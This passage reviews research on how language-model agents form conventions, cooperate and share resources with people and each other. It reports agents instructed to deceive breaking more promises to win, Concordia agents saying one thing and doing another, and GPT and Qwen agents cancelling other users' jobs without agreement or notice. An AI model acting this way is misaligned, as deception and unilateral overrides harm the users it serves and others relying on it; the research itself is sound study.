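Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may already know how such games end, because the research is probably in their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and knew to repeat a successful choice. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the bias differs in strength and direction between models, which is hard to attribute to training data alone. Knowing the game could explain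 why agents stick with a successful letter, but not why they settle on M rather than Q. The objection applies more strongly to the speed of agreement, since models may agree more slowly in tasks they do not recognise.

Agents may also follow a majority without any reward for matching. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which agents saw everyone's choice between two arbitrary options and then chose again. Most models tended to pick the more popular option. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement only in groups of up to about 30, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so in groups of 1,000. In a similar test, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's pull was as strong or slightly stronger in larger groups, up to the maximum size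 of 500.

### People paired with GPT-5

People can form conventions with each other, and so can language models, but people and models have more trouble forming them together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), one partner described a *tangram*, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces, and the other had to pick it out of ten. The partners swapped roles each turn and described every figure five times.

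Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 agents started at 56% and reached 99%, but still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only 70%.

People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes or combined the two. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as brief as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but were still much less accurate than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret the figures similarly, as well as describe them in a similar style.

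### Groups of 24 with a varying share of agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied larger groups of 24 members, who met a new random partner in each of 40 rounds. Both partners saw the same tangram and wrote one English sentence about it. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their pay. The AI agents used the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B and had instructions to earn as many points as possible. The people knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

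The score came from a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. Identical sentences score 1. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the average score over all pairs of members in the last round. The last three columns of the table follow from the make-up of each group.

| Agents in the group | Agreement | Compared with people alone | Pairs of two people | Mixed pairs | Pairs of two agents |
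|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8.0% | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1% | 43% | 46% | 10% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −14.5% | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3% | 5% | 39% | 55% |

Agreement rose slightly with a few agents, fell sharply with more and recovered when agents were the large majority. The mix of pairs explains part of this pattern. If people and agents each agreed among themselves but not with each other, agreement would be lowest in an evenly split group, which has the most mixed pairs. Agreement was lower with eight agents than with 12, however, so the mix does not fully explain the result. The recovery at 75% agents is also weak evidence of agreement among people, because only 5% of the pairs in that group were between two people.

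Chen and colleagues also measured how far each side moved towards the other's opening descriptions. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further than the people, although with so few agents this could be chance. In every group with more agents, the people moved further. The researchers conclude that a few agents help people agree on a human description, that a large majority of agents draws people towards the agents' description, and that in between, neither side adapts enough.

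### Why people moved further

The agents started with an advantage because their first descriptions were much more alike than people's, so a person who met several agents saw similar wording each time. The agents also changed less from round toround. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. Both groups' wording became more stable in the last 20 rounds.

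However, participants were less willing to adopt a description when they thought it came from an AI. After the game, each participant reviewed nine of their meetings, guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Ratings were about 0.46 points lower for partners they thought were AI, after controlling for the description's length and its similarity to the participant's own description and to the group's. Ratings were higher for descriptions close to the group average.

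With more agents, the group's average wording moves towards theirs, so conforming to the group increasingly means following the agents. In the group with 75% agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took to be AI, but they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with 12.5% agents did. This suggests they adopted the agents' wording without much liking it.

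The evidence that people first resist and later conform is indirect, because it comes mainly from comparing groups with different shares of agents, not from following the same people over time. The group with 75% agents included only six people. Pressure to conform appeared to increase between the groups, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### From rabbits to triangles

The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents reached similar levels of agreement on very different descriptions. People tended to see an animal or an object doing something, and words such as "rabbit" and "sit" were common in the first group. The second group preferred words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated the descriptions on scales from 0 to 1:

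| Feature of the description | 12.5% agents | 75% agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the shape to something real | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Treats the shape as a whole | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Describes an action or scene | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Two other language models gave similar results. Chen and colleagues argue that a list of parts is harder to remember and harder for newcomers to adopt, but they tested neither claim. Jones and colleagues' results give some support to the concern about efficiency, since pairs of GPT-5 agents needed about nine times as many words as pairs of people by the end.

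To find out who shaped the result, Chen and colleagues traced the final words and ideas back to the rounds in which they first appeared. They scored the agents' contribution from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that agents and people used a word or idea equally often per member in those early rounds. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 0.607 for words. The researchers describe this as 60.7% of the final words, but the score already adjusts for the number of agents, so it means that agents contributed modestly more per member than people did. For ideas, the agents scored only about 0.36. When they made up three quarters of the group, they scored 1 for ideas, so all the ideas that lasted came from them.

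A group can therefore adopt the agents' vocabulary while people still supply most of the ideas. A designer who checked only the wording would not notice when people stopped supplying most of them.

### Adaptable, persistent and weaker agents

In three further groups in which 33.3% of the members were agents, the researchers changed the agents' behavior. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners' wording and those in another to keep their own wording. In the third, they used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column of the table divides the agents' score for ideas by their score for words, so a value below 1 means the agents influenced the wording more than the ideas.

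| Agents | Agreement | Ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to adopt partners' wording | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Persistent agents had more influence over the ideas, but the group agreed less. This seems to conflict with results from human groups in which a committed minority of 25 to 31% won over most of the others. But that minority used a single name, and people earned nothing for a near match. Here, a description that partly resembles the agents' sentence still earns points, so people have less reason to give up their own. Forty rounds may also have been too few.

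Chen and colleagues think the weaker model restored agreement because it could not keep its wording consistent, which left people free to agree among themselves. This can only be part of the explanation, because more than half of the pairs in that group included an agent. Agreement could hardly have reached 0.725 unless the agents also came to agree fairly closely with the people.

For a designer who wants people to shape a group's conventions, the results support using a small share of agents that adapt to their partners. Telling agents to adapt reduced their influence over ideas but did not restore agreement when they made up 33.3% of the group, so the designer would still need to limit their number. Using a weaker model did restore agreement, but that model would probably be worse at its other tasks. Nobody has tested whether a capable model could adapt as readily.

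Chen and colleagues also argue that agents should be identifiable, because people's reluctance to copy a machine helps protect human conventions. But participants only guessed who was an agent, so the experiment does not show how labeling agents would affect people's behavior. They suggest using a moderate share of agents to delay agreement in brainstorming, but did not measure whether the disagreement led to better ideas.

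These conclusions rest on very few groups, since the experiment's 127 human participants were just enough for one group in each of its eight conditions. The significance tests compare members who influenced one another for 40 rounds, so they cannot show how much two groups with the same share of agents would differ. One group may have found a good analogy early. Repeating each condition several times would show whether the fall at 33.3% is real.

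Every group also described the same tangram, all the agents came from one family of models, and the people were recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English. No group was made up only of agents, so the results do not show how much worse the agents did in mixed groups than they would have done with only other agents.

### Who meets whom

In Chen and colleagues' groups, anyone could meet anyone else, whereas people and agents at work mostly deal with a few regular contacts. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of such networks on up to 100,000 simulated agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. To make simulations this large feasible, they used recorded probabilities of four language models' responses to each possible history instead of running the models at every step.

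Sparse networks slowed agreement by up to 12 times and occasionally changed the result. GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" nearly always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but usually settled on "he" when each had only four fixed contacts. For one pair of words, large groups of Llama agents agreed only if they had a few regular contacts, because neighbours could agree locally first and that agreement then spread.

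The researchers also measured how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention among 10,000 agents. The table gives the median share for two kinds of network. In the uneven network, a few agents have far more contacts than the rest.

| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Most contacts | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Fewest contacts | 35% | 15% |

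In the uneven network, the best-connected agents averaged about 55 contacts and the least connected about four. A well-connected agent therefore took part in nearly 13 times as many meetings and could repeat its word to many more partners. In the colouring game, slightly random bots also helped people most from well-connected positions, so a designer who gives agents such positions should protect them from outsiders.

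For most models, conventions were easier to overturn in networks than in populations where any agent could meet any other, so tests without a network can make a convention look more stable than it is. Llama was an exception, because its preferred words were harder to displace in sparse networks. The agents chose between only two words and remembered only five meetings. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes a simpler simulation in which committed agents could move around the network. In most settings, they eventually converted everyone.

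Longer memory can make agents settle on conventions faster or more slowly, depending on the network connecting them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three fixed contacts. Agents that remembered more meetings took longer to settle in networks without tight clusters. They settled sooner in clustered or centralised networks, but often on several rival conventions. A designer therefore cannot assume that the whole group agrees just because agents have stopped changing their wording.

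## Cooperative agents facing exploitation

Someone who adopts a partner's word for a shape loses almost nothing, even if the partner never reciprocates. A cooperator in a social dilemma gives up more, and the benefit can go entirely to someone who gives nothing back, as it did when altruistic cars left the faster road to selfish drivers. Those cars could not respond to individual drivers, but an agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can make its cooperation depend on what the partner does.

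### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both *defect* (refuse to cooperate). If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An *unconditional cooperator* always cooperates and a *defector* never does. A *conditional cooperator* bases its choice on its partner. The best-known version is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The table shows what each strategy earns over ten rounds.

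| Strategy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Defector | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first round, when it scores 0 and the defector scores 5. Both score 1 in each of the other nine rounds.

Suppose that a share *a* of a population consists of unconditional cooperators, the rest are defectors, and everyone meets at random. A cooperator earns 30*a* on average. A defector earns 50*a* + 10(1 − *a*), or 10 + 40*a*, which is 10 + 10*a* more than a cooperator. No controlled share is therefore large enough to make unconditional cooperation the better strategy, and adding cooperators widens the gap, from 10 points when *a* is 0 to 20 as *a* approaches 1.

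If the controlled agents play tit-for-tat instead, each earns 30*a* + 9(1 − *a*), or 9 + 21*a*, while a defector earns 14*a* + 10(1 − *a*), or 10 + 4*a*. Tit-for-tat earns more when 17*a* is greater than 1, so the controlled share must exceed 1/17, or about 5.9%, compared with 75% in the stag hunt. The threshold is so low because tit-for-tat earns only 1 point less than defecting against a defector, and 16 points more against another tit-for-tat player.

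This advantage depends on long relationships. With *n* rounds, the threshold is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is 33% for three rounds and 0.5% for 100. With two rounds or fewer, tit-for-tat never gets ahead.

Unconditional cooperators can also undermine conditional ones. If half of a population plays tit-for-tat, 40% always cooperate and 10% always defect, tit-for-tat players earn 27.9 points and defectors earn 28. The defectors do poorly against tit-for-tat but make up for it by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. Deploying some agents that never retaliate therefore makes defection more attractive to outsiders.

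An outsider that knows when the game ends can exploit tit-for-tat too. It earns 32 instead of 30 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. If both players expect defection in the tenth round, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many experiments therefore leave the number of rounds uncertain.

### Mistaken moves

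Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round, but one defects by accident in the second. In the third round, the other player copies that defection, while the player who made the mistake copies the other's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until the end and earn 28 and 23 instead of 30 each. Another mistake might restore cooperation or lead both to defect.

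The next table assumes that every move, including a defector's, has the same chance of coming out as its opposite.

| Chance of a mistake per move | Tit-for-tat's total against tit-for-tat | Controlled share needed to beat defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 27.4 | 11.3% |
| 10% | 25.6 | 19.7% |

The damage from mistakes grows with the length of the game. However rare mistakes are, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round in the long run, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. A common remedy is to forgive some defections at random, but a fixed rate of forgiveness may be too generous to one partner and too harsh to another.

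In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) tested agents that estimate whether a defection was deliberate. Let *p* be the agent's estimate that its partner intends to cooperate and ε the chance of a mistake. After a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

*p*ε / (*p*ε + (1 − *p*)(1 − ε))

Suppose an agent's partner defects, and partners do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time. If the agent was 95% sure beforehand that its partner meant to cooperate, the probability that the defection was a mistake is 68%, and the agent has reason to forgive. If it was only 80% sure, the probability is 31%.

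The researchers ran games of 5,000 rounds with the same payoffs as above. Without mistakes, two of these agents cooperated almost all the time. Their cooperation collapsed when the mistake rate rose from 10% to 15%. At 15%, both cooperated in only a quarter of rounds, while two agents that always meant to cooperate would both have done so in 72% of rounds.

The agents could still tell mistakes from hostility quite accurately. But they planned five rounds ahead, and the estimated chance that a partner would keep cooperating for all five fell from 61% to 26%. Each agent therefore retaliated, which gave the other good reason to do the same. Cooperation did not collapse in this way with a tit-for-tat partner, whose rule never changed. A method for judging intentions can work well with a predictable outsider and still fail between two controlled agents. The agents also knew the true mistake rate,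 which a deployed agent would have to estimate.

### People who exploit cooperative machines

People sometimes cooperate even when defecting would benefit them more. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that participants did this less with AI agents than with people, even though they expected both to be equally cooperative. They cooperated less only when it served their own interests, so a general dislike of machines is an unlikely explanation. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents. A NOMIS Foundation summary describes nine experiments using four classic games and a new one.

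One of these was the Trust game, in which the first player can either end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. A person in the second role already knows that the first player has cooperated, so fear of betrayal cannot explain a selfish choice.

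*Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU Munich, where several of the researchers worked, gives an example from traffic. If nobody lets automated cars merge, they will form their own traffic jams at the side of the road.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this behaviour is not universal. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan to play the Trust game or a prisoner's dilemma and compared them with 604 people from the earlier research in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. This went against the researchers' prediction that people in Japan would also exploit machines to some extent.

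Both samples were recruited online, and each person played a single round. With no later round, the machines could not retaliate, so these experiments measure how people treat cooperative machines when exploiting them has no consequences.

Repeated play does not necessarily remove people's bias against cooperating with machines. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot, and experiencing the bot's cooperation did not overcome their initial bias. Designers who disclose that an agent is a machine may therefore have to accept less cooperation.

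Communication can help. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) developed an algorithm that chooses among several strategies according to how well they perform, and sends simple messages to propose a plan or respond to a betrayal. With these messages, the algorithm and its human partners cooperated about as much as pairs of people did. From the messages, people could learn what the algorithm was proposing and what would happen if they refused, which they would otherwise have had to infer from its moves. The 2019 result suggests such messages may be less effective once people know a machine is sending them.

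### From Melting Pot to Concordia

In the prisoner's dilemma, players know which choice is cooperative. In most social situations, an agent has to work that out, as well as whether its partners will cooperate. Melting Pot, a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, introduced a way to test whether agents can do this. It separates an environment's rules from the "background" players in it, so the same agent can face familiar rules with new partners. The Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, brought this approach to agents that act and communicate in ordinary language.

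The contest, held in late 2024, attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the teams had to use the same language model, so they competed on the surrounding code, which assembled the model's prompts, stored a memory of events and could perform calculations. A separate program, the Game Master, processed each character's attempted actions, determined what happened and sent the characters what they could observe.

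There were five kinds of setting. In the labour dispute, workers can strike together for higher wages, but each is tempted to keep working and earn a day's pay. In the reality show, contestants talk before playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the third setting, leaders of two villages negotiate a defence against raiders. The other two involve haggling over fruit and choosing a pub.

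The organisers based the background characters on common patterns of human behaviour. Some were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only under certain conditions. As in Melting Pot, copies of a submitted agent outnumbered the background characters in *resident* scenarios and were outnumbered by them in *visitor* scenarios.

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones. The teams did not know the details of the setting, the other characters' strategies or the life story their agent would receive. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but a few contained uncooperative characters to check whether an agent would protect itself.

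The organisers rescaled each agent's own results so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. They also gave each agent an Elo rating, a chess measure that rises when an agent does better than its rivals. An agent's own results are a sensible measure of cooperation only if cooperating is the way to do well, which the organisers tried to ensure when they designed the scenarios. The score does not show whether the background characters gained or lost.

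### Where the Concordia agents failed

Results varied greatly between scenarios. In one, the average score approached 0.9, compared with 0.426 overall. Only five of the 25 entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Smith and colleagues estimated each agent's abilities from its scores and from labels describing what each scenario required. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means recognising uncooperative acts and responding to make them less attractive, as tit-for-tat does by retaliating. These estimates are indirect because the organisers assigned the labels before the contest, based on what they thought each scenario would require.

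A review of the agents' logs found that some became distracted from their task, acted selfishly or lost track of their goals. Several teams also reported that agents said one thing and did another. A broken promise looks the same to a partner whether the cause is confusion or selfishness, so it could provoke retaliation just as a mistaken move does.

After the first stage, the five highest-rated entries and the baseline played in a final against one another.

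| Agent | Rating in the first stage | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

Megamind went from first place to last. It had several "expert" personalities and chose whichever seemed best for countering its opponents. The winner, Cgcal, looked for common ground with other agents while tracking its own expected profit.

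The evidence that seeking common ground works better with capable partners is thin. In the first stage, only 26 points separated the top five. On the usual Elo scale, that means the first would beat the fifth about 54% of the time, so the five were nearly tied. Under three other ways of ranking the finalists, Cgcal also came first, but Megamind came fourth. The change in ranking better supports the conclusion that results with one set of partners may not carry over to another.

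Two teams tried to exploit the resident scenarios with agents that recognised and cooperated with copies of themselves. This was not enough to do well in a population that also contained other agents, and the two entries, Secret Aigent and Sherlock, finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline.

### Learning to infer a partner's behaviour

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a way to train agents to recognise during play what kind of partner they have. The agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. A lone defector gets 2 points and its partner loses 1.

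Each agent plays half of its training games with another learning agent and half with simple partners that remember only the last round. Five random numbers determine how likely a simple partner is to cooperate, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agent does not know who it is playing with, so it has to infer this from the partner's moves and adjust during the game.

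This ability to adjust makes the agent vulnerable. Suppose an exploiter always defects after the agent defects, but cooperates only 75% of the time after the agent cooperates. Each time the agent cooperates, it loses 1 point in that round and gains an average of 1.5 in the next. The agent therefore does best by continuing to cooperate, even though it averages only 0.5 points per round while the exploiter averages 1.25.

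The researchers found something similar when they stopped an adaptable agent from learning further between games and trained a new agent against it. With one of their two training methods, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, which means that, with these payoffs, the adaptable agent could have earned at most 0.5.

They then trained two exploiters against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, so both became more cooperative, first within games and then through further training. This result depends on continued learning. If two agents followed the 75% rule without changing it, each would cooperate a little less often than the other had in the previous round, and they would gradually reach mutual defection.

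Two control experiments support the explanation. Agents ended up defecting when they trained only with other learning agents, and also when they received information about their partner at the start of each game and had no need to infer anything. In the main experiment, which used the full mix of partners and gave no such information, both training methods led to cooperation.

Vulnerability therefore leads to mutual cooperation only when both agents can exploit each other and both keep learning. When only one could learn between games, it exploited the other. If a company stops training its agents before deployment, outsiders who continue to learn could exploit them. The process was also unstable with one of the two methods. In the separate test with two exploiters, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection.

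The training also does not produce agents that cooperate with everyone. When they inferred that a simple partner would not respond to their behaviour as tit-for-tat does, they mostly defected. They would probably also defect against an outsider who always cooperated. The experiments used small neural networks and a single game, so it is uncertain whether language-model agents would learn to cooperate in this way.

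### Reputations, mediators and contracts

Designers can also change the situation so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several mechanisms for doing this with language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The models played four social dilemmas under instructions to maximise their own points. Without any of the mechanisms, all the recent models defected almost every time.

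With *repetition*, two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see each other's recent moves. With *reputation*, each player gets a new partner every round but can see that partner's record.

*Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party whose rules everyone knows. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who refuses to delegate then gets at most 1 if its partner delegates, instead of the 2 it would get by delegating too.

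*Contracts* change the payoffs through payments between the players. In the same game, they could agree that whoever defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that these mechanisms can all make cooperation an equilibrium, including both versions of reputation they tested. Players see only their partner's record in one version, and also see the records of the partner's earlier partners in the other. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not determine which one a population will reach. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn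 more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is encouraging about selfish agents, but payoffs there rose partly because models that handled the mechanisms badly, such as GPT-4o, became rare. A designer cannot remove such models from other people's products, so the middle column is a better guide to an unselected population.

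The weak results for reputation matter for agents that meet many strangers. The models usually defected against partners who had just defected, as a conditional cooperator would. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward. More information about past interactions made the results worse, although in theory it should help distinguish partners who exploit others from those who punish exploiters.

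Mediation and contracts worked better, but agents acting for different users would have to accept the same mediator or contract, and someone would have to enforce the payments. GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model often failed to delegate even when they stood to gain.

### Promises without enforcement

Many agreements are made without a mediator or contract. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied such agreements in a board game based on Risk. Four players fight over a map, and each needs to capture two secret regions. They can negotiate in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

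Forty people from a university played 82 games in total, each game against three AI agents, and won 41.5% of the games. Agents from the same pool of six models won 22% when they took over the people's starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the pool, won 44.6%, so the best agents could match people.

People gave less away than the agents did, promising to send troops 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 times for the average agent. They kept 65% of their agreements and the agents kept 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 78%, was significantly more reliable than people.

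The researchers then changed the agents' instructions and tested them in games against other AI agents. An agent that could not negotiate won 12% of games, compared with 22% for an unmodified agent, so cooperation helped even though each game had only one winner. Telling an agent to bargain harder raised its win rate to 31%. Telling it to deceive others when necessary raised the rate to 33%, while the share of agreements it kept fell from 71% to 62%.

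Only one player can win, so these gains meant losses for the others. They show that an agent can benefit from breaking its promises when its partners mostly keep theirs. If every player received the same instructions, the advantage would largely disappear, and all the players would be less able to rely on each other's promises.

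## Personal AI agents sharing limited resources

People who share a budget or a calendar usually have room for a compromise, but their AI agents often fail to reach one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested language-model agents that each acted for a different user but drew on the same resource. The users as a group usually did worse than when a single agent acted for everyone.

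### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent called the *coordinator* receives every user's request. In the other two, each user has a separate agent. These agents can write to one another in a *messaging team* but not in a *silent team*. The agents in a team all run on the same model, but they have no common goal or agreed plan.

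| Setting | Shared resource | Users | Scenarios | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Tokens for one night's jobs | 4, 8 or 16 | 25 | Value of the jobs completed |
| Release queue | Machines that test code before a deadline | 4 | 3 | Value of the code changes released |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 17 to 52 | 24 | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked |
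| Group orders | A food order or travel booking | 4, 8 or 16 | 25 | One user's special request honoured |

The scores for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable value. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The release queue used only the Claude models, and the group orders used every model except Qwen. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle one at a time, so that differences between arrangements would reflect coordination. All the scenarios except the release queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

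### A budget that runs out overnight

In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, but their jobs need 288 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher says about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch decision, so every gap matters |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | For a paper, with later ones adding less |
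| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 stages of one project | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

All the jobs start automatically, and each researcher's set takes 15 hours. Together the jobs use about 320,000 tokens a minute. Unless an agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, before any job has finished, and the group gets nothing.

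A sensible plan would use 99 million tokens to run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, and would stop Omar's and Rosa's. Under the scoring rule, five of Viktor's experiments are worth 81.5% as much as all ten. A coordinator can work this out because it reads all four requests. In a team, each agent starts with only its own user's request, and some agent has to stop jobs that another user wants or give up its own user's jobs.

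Averaged over all the scenarios, the two Claude models achieved these shares of the best possible value:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Messaging team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, most agents never did anything. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. While the number of users quadrupled, the number of agents managing the budget fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 for Sol.

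A likely reason is that nobody was responsible for the budget as a whole. An agent whose jobs are already running can leave the cuts to others, and a larger team has more agents to leave them to. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were correlated with low participation, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished. These correlations don't prove causation, but the arithmetic in the example shows how unfinished jobs can use up the whole budget.

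The software let any agent cancel any job, although it recorded who had done so. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other users' jobs without agreement or notice an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these cancellations usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because stopping a job that cannot finish saves tokens for one that can. But the score adds up everyone's completed work, so it can rise even when a user loses jobs without having any say.

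### Adding a team lead

If teams fail because nobody sets priorities, adding an agent to set them should help. The researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In another, the lead gave advice and the other agents could still change jobs.

Every version raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, but not in groups of 16. Advice alone also worked, which suggests that the teams needed someone to choose more than they needed someone with the power to enforce the choice.

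The comparison with the coordinator is not quite fair, though, because the researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also forced them to discard many runs. For Sonnet 5 with four users and a lead who ranked jobs by value and had sole control, 79 of 200 runs remained.

### A release queue with too little time

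A lead was less reliable in the release queue. Four users each want an agent to repair a code change and get it into a software release. Each change must first pass automatic tests on a shared machine. In the hardest scenario, testing all four changes takes 130 minutes on the only machine, but the deadline is in 105 minutes. The best plan releases a security fix and two other repairs, and leaves out a formatting feature that can wait.

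Across three scenarios, messaging teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. When a team released two changes, the more valuable one went first in 19 to 49% of cases, whereas a random order would put it first in 50%. The queue took changes in order of arrival, so a quick repair could go ahead of an important one.

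These are the results for the hardest scenario:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Messaging team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a lead, everyone knows the priorities | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change at the start | 95% | 96% |
| Team without a lead, everyone knows the priorities | 97% | 67% |
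| The same, with instructions to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a written agreement to rank by value | 81% | 58% |

A lead without guidance made both teams worse. The lead seems to have hurt the Opus 5 team even when everyone knew the release manager's order of priority, since the team reached 45% with a lead and 97% without one. Sonnet 5 agents did well only when they knew the order and someone also told them that the last change was out. The same instruction lowered the Opus 5 team's score, and in the other two scenarios it left that team at about 80%, below its score without any remedy.

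Most results with stated priorities come from only five runs per scenario, so small differences mean little. The coordinator did not know the release manager's order either, so a score above 79% shows only that a well-instructed team can beat a less informed coordinator. It does not show that separate agents are better when both have the same information.

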